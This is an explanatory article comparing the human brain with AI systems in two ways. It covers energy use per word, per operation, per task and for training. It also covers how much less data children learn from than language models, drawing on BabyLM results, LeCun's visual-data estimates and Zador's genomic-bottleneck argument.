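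Comparing a brain with a data centre is no better, because a brain serves one person and a data centre can serve millions. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was handling a billion messages a day. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI's energy use, puts a short chat answer at 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, a billion answers a day would draw a constant 14 megawatts, about as much as 700,000 brains. If 700,000 people answered the messages instead, working day and night, they would have about a minute for each one.

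Dividing a data centre's power by its number of users can mislead in the other direction. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled a university with 20,000 students and estimated that its AI use takes 17.3 megawatt-hours a year. This averages a tenth of a watt per student, but the figure is low mostly because students spend most of the day not using AI, so a fair comparison has to measure the energy used for the same work.

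### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 6 joules per spoken word assumes that a person speaks 200 words a minute. At 100 words a minute it would be 12 joules, and at 300 it would be 4. Olin-Ammentorp estimated the energy language models use per word from public measurements of twelve models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, doubling the energy per token because a word is about two tokens on average. As a group, the models used distinctly less energy per word than people.

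Those measurements cover only the graphics chips. To include the rest of the server and the building's cooling, Bahi multiplies such figures by 1.72, a ratio taken from Google's data. A short answer from a commercial chatbot uses an estimated 0.34 watt-hours, or 1,224 joules. Bahi puts the length of such an answer at 250 to 500 tokens, or about 125 to 250 words by Olin-Ammentorp's conversion. That gives 5 to 10 joules a word, about the same as a person talking. The energy estimate is fairly solid, because five independent estimates for ordinary chatbots lie between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours.

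Talking favors the brain in this comparison, though, because people can speak 200 words a minute when they already know what they want to say. Someone who spends an hour writing a 500-word memo uses 144 joules of brain energy per word. A model uses about as much energy per word for a memo as for small talk, unless it does a lot of reasoning first.

### Energy per operation

Counting words assumes that words are a good measure of thought. Olin-Ammentorp's second comparison avoids this assumption by counting signals crossing synapses. The brain transmits 3.5 to 35 trillion of these per joule. The equivalent step in an artificial network is to multiply an input by a parameter and add the result to a running total. Olin-Ammentorp compared the brain with 170 AI accelerators, which are chips designed for this kind of arithmetic. Most performed fewer than 3.5 trillion of these steps per joule, but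 some of those that used less precise numbers, stored in 8 or 4 bits, approached or passed that figure.

Chips have since become more efficient. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* reports that Nvidia's B300, at its lowest precision, uses about a quarter of the energy per operation of the 2022-era H100. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 imply about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so the B300 should perform roughly 11 trillion, well within the brain's range. Using low precision doesn't obviously make the comparison unfair, because Olin-Ammentorp cites evidence that a synapse's strength holds only about 4.7 bits of information.

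This is still the weaker of the two comparisons. Chip makers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and they quote peak speeds that real programs rarely reach. Carlsmith also allowed a range of 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic signal, and at 100 the brain would be far more energy-efficient than any of these chips.

### Why a chatbot is cheap only in company

To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. A model with 10 billion 8-bit parameters occupies 10 gigabytes, and moving that much data can take more energy than the arithmetic. Companies therefore use batching, which means processing many people's requests together so that each trip through the model's parameters serves all of them. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

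*E*(*b*) = *m* + *k*/*b*

where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the energy needed to move the parameters, and *m* is the energy each request needs for itself. Suppose *k* is 30 joules and *m* is 1 joule. A single user's token would take 31 joules, but in a batch of 30 each token would take only 2. Larger batches eventually stop saving much energy, and they make everyone wait longer for the next word.

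AI loses its energy advantage per word when a server has too few simultaneous users. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured 29.8 joules per token for a whole server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 60 joules a word, ten times the figure for a person talking. These chips can use far less energy per token when they are busy, so the server was probably handling few requests at a time.

A brain can't spread its energy use across many users, because it has only one. It also stores much more than a single chip. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain holds 59 to 590 terabytes, based on the number of synapses and 4.7 bits per synapse. The largest of the 170 accelerators holds 288 gigabytes, so matching the brain's memory would take at least 200 of those chips, and perhaps 2,000. It isn't clear that a machine would need that much memory, since language models store many facts in far less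 space. But the brain keeps all of its memory beside the circuits that use it, and runs on 20 watts in total.

### Energy per finished task

Word count is a poor measure of work when a model writes thousands of words that nobody reads. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. Agents call a model repeatedly to plan, run programs, read the results and fix mistakes. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026) estimate that a typical query to a leading model uses 0.31 watt-hours, but that long reasoning and agentic queries use more than ten times as much. These queries generate more tokens, and a server can handle fewer such queries at once.

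*Where Does the Energy Go?* shows how the extra tokens raise energy use on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. With reasoning on, the model wrote about 10,500 tokens per problem and used 313,000 joules. With reasoning off, it wrote about 6,000 tokens and used 178,000 joules. The energy per token was almost identical. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, and a brain uses 14,400 joules in 12 minutes. With reasoning on, the model therefore used about 22 times as much energy per problem as a contestant's brain, though a busier server would have narrowed the gap.

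The best evidence about ordinary work comes from *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran five models on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as building a website or turning a shop investigator's notes into a report, and measured the energy used by the chips and memory. Another AI model compared each result with an expert's, with the sources hidden. If the tested model's work was at least as good as the expert's, the researchers credited it with the time the expert had taken, minus its own running time; otherwise it got no credit.

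The model that produced the most value, GLM 5.2, used 119 watt-hours per task and saved an average of 1.64 hours of expert time. A brain uses 33 watt-hours in 1.64 hours, so GLM 5.2 used between three and four times as much energy as a brain would for the same work. Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B came much closer, using 27 watt-hours to save about an hour of expert time, in which a brain uses about 21 watt-hours.

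Several things could shift these ratios. The measurements don't include cooling. The AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. The time GLM 5.2 saved per joule fell by 65% when Zeinali and colleagues compared it with experts who had used AI themselves. On the other hand, some of the energy was used to make the models run faster. Running another model on eight chips instead of one used 3.2 times the energy, cut the running time by only 22%, and produced work of about the same value.

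Coding agents can use even more. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who wrote the article in The Climate Brink, analyzed eight weeks of his logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His 1,138 prompts triggered about 14,000 model calls and used an estimated 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. About 96% of the tokens were text the agent was rereading, and only 0.4% were text it wrote. On an average day, his agents used 3 kilowatt-hours, about as much as six brains.

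Anthropic doesn't publish its models' energy use, so Hausfather had to apply other people's estimates of the energy per token. He is also a heavy user. Another programmer, Simon Couch, estimated 41 watt-hours for a median session, compared with about 600 for Hausfather's. Bahi calls the figures for agents the least certain in the database because they describe only two people's use.

Hausfather also doesn't say how long his tasks would have taken without AI. But it is possible to calculate how long a task would have to take a person for AI to use less energy:

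| AI's work | Energy | Counting the brain during working hours | Counting the brain all day | Counting the whole body all day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 20 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Professional task (GLM 5.2) | 119 Wh | 6 hours | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| Request to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7½ hours | 2½ hours | 30 minutes |

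The two right-hand columns assume that a person works eight hours a day, but they count the energy that the brain, or a 100-watt body, uses over all 24. If a request to a coding agent replaces a full day's programming, AI uses less energy however one counts. If it replaces an hour's work, AI uses more than the brain but less than the body. There is a good case for counting some of the body's energy, because most estimates for AI include the data centre's cooling and power supply, and the heart and lungs do similar jobs for the brain.

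The table leaves out failed attempts. Suppose an agent uses 3 watt-hours on each attempt and succeeds one time in four. Each success then takes 12 watt-hours on average, including the failed attempts. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) calculates energy per success in this way for models whose parameters have been rounded to fewer bits to save energy. The version that uses the least energy per token may not use the least per completed task, because it may need many more tokens, or more attempts, to finish.

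Small models on personal devices involve the same trade-off. *AgentStop* (2026) found that a programming agent on a consumer device used about 3 watt-hours on each task it failed, with attempts lasting up to 8 to 10 minutes. A brain uses that much in nine minutes. So machines that draw roughly as much power as a brain can already attempt real programming problems, but they fail at many that a skilled person could solve.

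Averages also hide how unevenly people use AI. Garland and Heneghan estimate that the most demanding 10% of requests account for about 60% of the energy. A comparison based on a typical chat message may therefore be accurate for that message but leave out most of the electricity AI uses.

### Raising a person and training a model

The comparison so far leaves out the energy that a brain and a model use to learn. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. At 100 watts, the whole body uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, though the true figure would be somewhat lower because children's bodies are smaller. Olin-Ammentorp argues for including the body because people use all of it to gather experience, and finds that 22 megawatt-hours is about the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

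Training larger models takes far more energy. Researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that GPT-3's training in 2020 used about 1.3 gigawatt-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 30.8 million chip-hours to train on chips rated at 700 watts, or about 22 gigawatt-hours if they ran at full power. Zador and colleagues give a figure of 50 gigawatt-hours for a leading model, enough to power about 14,000 human brains to age 20, or 2,300 whole bodies to age 25.

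The difference is huge when measured by the energy needed to produce one capable mind. But a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. If a model answered a billion messages a day for a year, the 50 gigawatt-hours used to train it would come to 0.14 watt-hours per message, adding about 40% to the energy of a short answer. If it answered a tenth as many, training would add 1.4 watt-hours per message, four times the energy of the answer itself.

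The energy a person's brain uses while learning can also be spread over their later work. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, so the brain's 3.5 megawatt-hours of learning adds 44 watt-hours to each hour of work, about twice what the brain uses in that hour. On these assumptions, learning accounts for a larger share of the energy used in human work than training does for a popular chatbot's answers.

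The figures for models are probably too low, because they cover a single training run and leave out the experiments before it. Models also go out of date and need replacing, while a person keeps learning throughout a career on the same 20 watts. Training normally adjusts all of a model's parameters, but a brain changes only some of its synapses in response to an experience.

### Altman's comparison

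Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question. On that basis, The American Bazaar quotes him as saying, "probably AI has already caught up". "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human", he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He counted about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, plus the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who learned to avoid predators and work out science.

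*Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates, and people online called the comparison "dystopian". Much of the objection was moral. Parents don't feed children in order to produce workers, so it is odd to count a child's food as energy used to produce the answers they later give as an adult. This is a good reason not to use the comparison to decide what people are worth, but it doesn't change how much energy each kind of learning takes.

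Another objection is that people will eat whether or not they use ChatGPT, so the electricity it uses adds to the world's energy use. For anyone planning power stations, this added demand matters more than which system is more efficient. Altman accepted that it was fair to ask about AI's total electricity use, and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power.

His point about evolution is weaker. Gizmodo objected that it compares a young industry with the whole of civilisation. He also counts the energy used by 100 billion ancestors towards a human's answers but not towards ChatGPT's, even though language models learn from text written by people.

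Altman's claim about answering questions holds up better, at least for short ones. At 0.34 watt-hours per answer, AI uses less energy than the brain of anyone who would need more than about a minute to answer. But Altman gave that figure in a June 2025 blog post, before OpenAI released GPT-5, and didn't explain how he had calculated it. Independent estimates support it for simple chat but not for reasoning models and agents, which may use more or less energy than a person depending on how much work they replace.

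### Chips built more like brains

Moving data takes a lot of energy, so one response is to build chips that move less of it. Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain, such as keeping memory next to the circuits that compute or doing work only when a signal arrives. Zador and colleagues cite Intel's Loihi 2, whose artificial neurons communicate in spikes and are otherwise idle. They describe the savings as substantial when few neurons are active at once, but their size depends heavily on the task and the chip used for comparison.

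The largest energy savings have come on small tasks. In 2018 the company Applied Brain Research used the first Loihi chip to detect a single spoken phrase. Excluding idle power, Loihi used about a hundredth as much energy per decision as a graphics chip and about a fifth as much as a low-power accelerator. The comparison is fair for a device that processes one person's speech but not for a data centre, because the graphics chip handled one input at a time and so couldn't save energy by batching.

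IBM's NorthPole doesn't use spikes, but it keeps all its working memory on the chip beside the processors. IBM reported in 2023 that NorthPole classified images with a twenty-fifth of the energy used by a graphics chip made with a comparable manufacturing process. The following year, IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole chips, which produced about 73 times as many tokens per joule as the graphics chip that responded fastest. This comparison also somewhat overstates NorthPole's advantage, because running a graphics chip for the fastest response gives up most of the benefit of batching.

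Gains have been smaller for language models on spiking hardware. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as conventional models on a small graphics chip and used half the energy. The largest models in use are thousands of times bigger, and the saving may not be the same at that size.

In October 2026, converting mainstream AI models to run on neuromorphic chips was still a five-to-ten-year goal for Zador and colleagues. They think wider use will require algorithms designed for spikes from the start. Their long-term target is a computer that does the work of today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt. It could still draw up to 50 times as much power as a brain, though those clusters also do far more work than one person.

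### Where the brain is still ahead

Machines have long used less energy than people for some kinds of mental work. Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, gives the example of adding 34,957 and 70,764. A calculator does this almost instantly, while a person might take 30 seconds, during which the brain uses 600 joules, vastly more than the calculator. Winchell proposes a version of the Turing test in which the questioner also sees how much energy went into each answer. This test might no longer work for an ordinary question, because a chatbot would use about 1,200 joules to answer it, as would the brain of a person who thought for a minute.

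Brains no longer use less energy than AI for every kind of mental work. For short pieces of writing, a busy data centre uses about as much energy as a brain or less. For longer tasks, the brain often still uses less if one counts only its own 20 watts during working hours, but the best measurements put the difference at a factor of a few rather than thousands. The brain's advantage may not last, because its power use is not changing, while Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025.

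No existing machine can do for one owner, on 20 watts, everything a brain does: see, move a body, hold a conversation, remember for decades and learn from each day without a separate training run. Current AI gets close to the brain's energy use by sharing a model among many people and leaving out much of this work. A robot that ran its own model on board, for one user, would lose the energy savings of batching and have to do more of the brain's other jobs, so 20 watts remains a very demanding target for it.

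## How much less data do people learn from?

People learn to talk and reason from far less text than language models do. Estimates of the total data people use range from several hundred thousand times less than models to ten times more, depending mostly on what counts as data.

### Words heard and words read

Researchers estimate how many words children hear by recording them at home, counting the words in samples and extrapolating. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) uses such studies to set rough bounds, from about 100,000 words a month for children who hear little speech up to about a million for those surrounded by talk. That adds up to between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week might have taken in 400 million.

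The standard comparison is based on a child hearing 100 million words by early adolescence. A child who hears 700,000 words a month reaches that total at about age 12. Large language models train on more than 10 trillion tokens, or about 100,000 times as much. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which is 360,000 times the child's total. Many other companies keep their totals secret.

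Frank found that older, smaller models were trained on up to 100,000 times as much language as a child receives, and at least 1,000 times as much as the most literate adult. Frank (2025) later put the gap at about 1,000 to 10,000 times, and sometimes as much as a million times, in the summary of a talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. That is about how long it would take to hear GPT-3's 500 billion training tokens at 15,000 words a day. Qwen3's training text would take 6.6 million years at the same pace because Alibaba gave it more text, so the larger figure doesn't mean that Qwen3 learns 70 times less efficiently than GPT-3.

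The ratio measures how much text companies use, which can be far more than a model needs to become competent. As *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains, companies that expect heavy use of a model can save money by training a smaller one on more tokens. Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that some models get 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the amount that makes the best use of a training budget. Models also learn dozens of languages and more law and chemistry than any one person knows.

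A proper comparison of sample efficiency would measure how much data people and models need to reach the same level of performance. Frank warns that this is difficult, because researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a gap under fairer tests, since adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having been exposed to much less language.

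### Bytes and thoughts

Yann LeCun thinks that counting words misses most of what a child learns from. In early 2024 he estimated how much data reaches a child's brain through the two optic nerves by the age of four:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

A model's 10 trillion training tokens, at 2 bytes each, came to only 2 × 10¹³ bytes. LeCun concluded that the child had taken in 50 times as much data.

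In later talks, LeCun cut the rate to 1 byte per second for each fibre, which lowered the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes. By then he was comparing the child with a model trained on 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, so the two totals were almost equal. The lower rate fits the physiology better. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues used recordings from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. For both eyes, that is 2.5 million bytes per second, which is close to LeCun's revised figure of 2 million and far below his original 20 million.

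Counting inner thought also raises the human total. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) estimates from the speed of neurons that people think at about 10 tokens per second. Over 30 years, including sleep, that comes to about 10 billion tokens, but GPT-3 still trained on 50 times as many.

| What a person takes in or produces | Amount | Compared with a model trained on 30 trillion tokens |
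|---|---|---|
| Words heard by early adolescence | 100 million words | The model has 300,000 times as much |
| Inner thought over 30 years | 10 billion tokens | The model has 3,000 times as much |
| Signals from the eyes by age four (LeCun's revised rate) | 10¹⁴ bytes | About equal |
| Signals from the eyes by age four (LeCun's original rate) | 10¹⁵ bytes | The child has over ten times as much |

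The results differ so much because bytes vary in how much useful information they carry. A screen of random static delivers as many bytes as a film, but a viewer learns nothing from it. Much of what we see also closely resembles what we saw a second earlier, whereas people write text to pass on things they have already worked out.

Which bytes are useful also depends on what the learner is trying to learn. Vision surely teaches children a great deal about how cups fall and what faces look like, which a model trained only on text learns only through descriptions. But children born blind learn to talk and reason without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation. They still have touch and hearing, so the senses may matter a great deal, but learning language can't require huge amounts of visual data.

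Inner thought adds no new facts about the world, so it is more like extra computation on old data than extra data. It can still help, as going over old exercises helps a student. Kim and colleagues found that a new copy of a language model can outperform the original by learning from the original's predictions. But if a person's thoughts count as data, the text that a model generates during its own training should count too.

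Words are the most useful measure of data for language learning, because researchers can train a model on as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

### Models that read as much as a child hears

Every year since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM challenge have trained a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The standard collection includes speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles, though entrants may choose their own text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

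One of the main tests is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares representative models from this research. The best scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and a group's majority answer is right 96% of the time.

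*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words in the 2025 round did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Meta trains Llama models of that size on at least 10,000 times as much text. So people's data advantage over language models on this task is far smaller than 100,000-fold.

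Children have a much clearer advantage over language models on rarer constructions. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, not the first. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions, and that more text within that range didn't help. Children have roughly adult-like grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

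Small models also learn little about the world. The best model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), trained on 100 million words, scored 78% on the grammar test BLiMP but only 55% on a test of elementary world knowledge, where guessing scores 50%. It scored 22% on a test of tracking objects as they moved between boxes, where guessing scores 20%.

Progress in the latest round has been slow. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their model led the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026, with an overall score of 42.25. The best model from anyone else scored 41.80. Qiushi Engine, an AI research system, developed their model by reading the literature, inventing methods and running the experiments. Even so, the leading models scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing scores 37.5%.

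The challenge only roughly matches childhood. Entrants can now train on the same text up to ten times, and the first two rounds set no limit, whereas a child hears most sentences once. But a child can also see what people are talking about and ask them questions. Giving models similar help has not achieved much so far. In 2024 no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organisers' own models, and the only entry in 2025 didn't either. These models learned from captioned pictures rather than a child's view of a room, so their results are weak evidence about how much vision helps children learn language.

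Models also don't seem to benefit much from the way adults talk to children. Bazin and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or of Wikipedia. Children may not need speech addressed to them either, since Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it.

### What a model learned from one child's camera

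In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the time he was awake. The model received 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and learned to match each utterance with the frames from the same moment without being told which word named which object.

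To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures from Sam's videos. It chose the right picture 62% of the time across 22 words, while guessing would have scored 25%. CLIP, an OpenAI model, scored 67%, but it was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, about 10,000 times as many captions as the smaller model had.

But the test used scenes from Sam's own surroundings. When Vong and colleagues showed their model photographs of objects against plain backgrounds, its score fell to 35% across 64 words, and CLIP did far better. The small model had learned how objects looked in Sam's surroundings more than how they look in general.

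The experiment shows that a fairly general learning method can learn some first words from a small part of one child's experience. It doesn't settle whether the model learns as efficiently as Sam. Most children know hundreds of words by 25 months, but Sam had about a hundred times as much experience as the model. He also had to pick words out of a stream of sound, while the model received them as text and trained on the same footage many times.

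### Equal practice at games and puzzles

Researchers can give a person and a machine the same game and the same amount of practice, but they have not always done so. In 2015 DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, with about 924 hours of play on each game. The professional tester whose scores it had to match had practised each game for about two hours, as Brenden Lake and colleagues pointed out in 2017, so DQN had almost 500 times as much experience.

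Researchers later created Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits a program to 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which beat the human tester's score on the median game. Machines had largely closed a 500-fold gap in data in six years, though EfficientZero did worse than the tester on almost half the games.

EfficientZero and the human tester had equal playing time, but they differed in other ways. EfficientZero replayed its two hours of experience many times during training and used a learned model of each game to plan ahead. The human tester had decades of experience with objects, ladders and other games, while EfficientZero started each game with no prior training.

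ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, counts actions instead of hours. Each of its puzzles is a small game without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for each completed level is

(actions a strong first-time human player needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

up to a maximum of 100%. If a person finishes a level in 20 actions and a model takes 40, the model scores 25%.

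People could solve every game when the benchmark came out, but the leading AI models all scored below 1%. Squaring the ratio exaggerates the gap, because a model that completed every level with ten times as many actions as the person would score only 1%. The results also date from March 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since. Still, these models were much worse than people at working out the rules of a new game by playing it, even though they had read more about games than any person could.

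### More computation instead of more data

AI companies have a practical reason to want models that learn from less data. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by 3%, while the computation companies use for training grows fourfold. The researchers therefore limited their training data to 200 million tokens and asked how good a model could get with unlimited computation.

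They measured quality by loss, which falls as a model gives higher probability to the words that come next in text it hasn't seen. The usual ways to use more computation are to train on the text more times or to make the model larger. With so little text, both eventually raised the loss because the models overfit, which means they memorised the text instead of learning patterns that applied to other text.

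Kim and colleagues reduced overfitting by strengthening weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, to about 30 times its usual level. Larger models then kept improving, and the loss followed the formula

loss ≈ 0.05 / *N*¹·⁰² + 3.43

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so 3.43 is the estimated limit for a single model. Training many 300-million-parameter models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the limit to 3.27. Using many models and making each one larger lowered it further, to a level that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach.

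That figure describes an infinite number of infinitely large models, so nobody will achieve it exactly, but much of the benefit is achievable in practice. Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the group's improvement. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, a group of models using 4 billion tokens did better than the standard method using 73 billion.

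Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach further in *q0*. They saved many versions of a model during a few long training runs, had later versions learn partly from earlier ones, and combined their predictions. With 100 million tokens and 960 total passes through the text, they matched the loss that a simple baseline would need 12.9 times as much data to reach. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the baseline would need an average of 16 times as much data to match their results. The models were still weak, scoring 49% on multiple-choice school science questions where guessing scores about 25%.

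Researchers can also generate more text to train on. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rephrase each document up to 32 times, which reduced the real text needed by a factor of 1.48. Having it insert explanations between parts of a document raised this factor to 1.80. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The researchers give evidence that the benefit doesn't come only from Llama's knowledge, but counting Llama's training data would greatly change the saving.

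It is unclear how much these methods would help the largest models. Kim and colleagues (2025) predict from their formulas that the savings from groups of models will persist with more data. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis studied repetition and paraphrasing instead in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), and found that extra computation becomes a poorer substitute for data as models and datasets grow. Even if a 12.9-fold saving applied to Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, the model would still need about 2.8 trillion, or 28,000 childhoods' worth of words.

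### Learning something new after training

Zador and colleagues contrast a child who learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples with language models that need effectively the entire internet. The child's handful leaves out the year or more already spent learning to make sense of shapes and movement, while the model's total includes all its training. A fairer comparison would be with a trained model learning one more category, which current models can often do from only a few examples.

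Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could use an invented word correctly in a sentence after reading its definition once. In 2024 Google tested Gemini 1.5 on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model was given a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. It translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, but it was worse than the person at translating from Kalamang into English.

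Seth Aycock and colleagues later found, in similar experiments, that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated examples. The models made little use of its explanations of grammar, which a human student would expect to rely on.

Models need a lot of data before they can learn a new task from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing BabyLM entries with prompts alone, without examples or task-specific training, but concluded that 100 million words were too few for reliable in-context learning to develop. They cite research suggesting that the mechanisms it requires appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 25 to 50 childhoods' worth of words, but at most 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token training run. Frank notes that children who have heard relatively little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

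What a model learns from a prompt is also temporary. Zador and colleagues point out that the text in a model's context is lost between sessions, and that changing the model's parameters to make new knowledge permanent can damage its existing knowledge. Someone who had studied Kalamang from the book could come back a week later, remember part of it and carry on, while Gemini would need the book in its prompt again.

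## Why do people need less data, and does that show a better learning method exists?

Some AI researchers treat human learning as an existence proof of its own. They argue that people learn from little data, so a far more sample-efficient way of learning must exist, and engineers could find or copy it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, called human learning "a proof that it can be done" in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

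Human learning proves that some system can become competent after one childhood's experience. But that system is a whole person, with a genome, a body and usually a family, and any of these might explain why people need so little data. Evolution may supply much of what a child seems to learn, in which case most of the data came from the lives of ancestors. If children learn most of what they know from sights, actions and lessons, counting words misses most of their data. The brain may also have a better learning method, or it may do more computation on each example. All of these explanations could be partly true, so it is more useful to ask how much each contributes.

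### A genome too small to list the brain's connections

Animals can do many things before they have had time to learn them. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse digs like its biological parents even when raised by a foster mother of the other species. Zador (2019) concludes in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning.

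The genome can't contain a wiring diagram of the human brain, though, because it is far too small. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. To list the brain's connections, the genome would have to say which neuron each synapse leads to. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so for 10¹⁴ synapses the list would need

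10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base pair encoded wiring. The list also leaves out the strength of each synapse. By Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, the strengths take up 59 to 590 terabytes, so they wouldn't fit in the genome either.

A simple enough animal's genome could specify every connection in its nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so recording whether each possible connection exists takes only about 91,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. A human genome is about 30 times as large as the worm's, but a human brain has roughly 300 million times as many neurons.

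Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome has to hold rules for growing a brain, and short rules can wire very large networks. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Other rules use molecules on the surface of cells to connect neurons with one chemical label to neurons with another. Neuroscientists broadly agree on this. Zador also conjectures that the bottleneck makes brains better by forcing evolution to keep only wiring that is useful in many situations. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so we could have evolved a larger one. But most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repetitive, so it is doubtful that a longer human genome would have held more instructions for the brain.

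A small genome can still save a learner a great deal of data, because a useful assumption can be short. Zador gives the example of continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10, but a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through those four points and then reach any value, such as 42. A learner that considers all such curves needs a fifth point to choose between them, while one that assumes a straight line needs only two points in total. An assumption like this is called an inductive bias, and it helps only if it is true.

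### Pretraining, or a search for a design?

The main phase of a language model's training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict huge amounts of text. Some people think evolution played a similar role for humans. On this view, a newborn is like a pretrained model that needs only a little extra training, so it is unfair to compare a child's 100 million words with a model's trillions.

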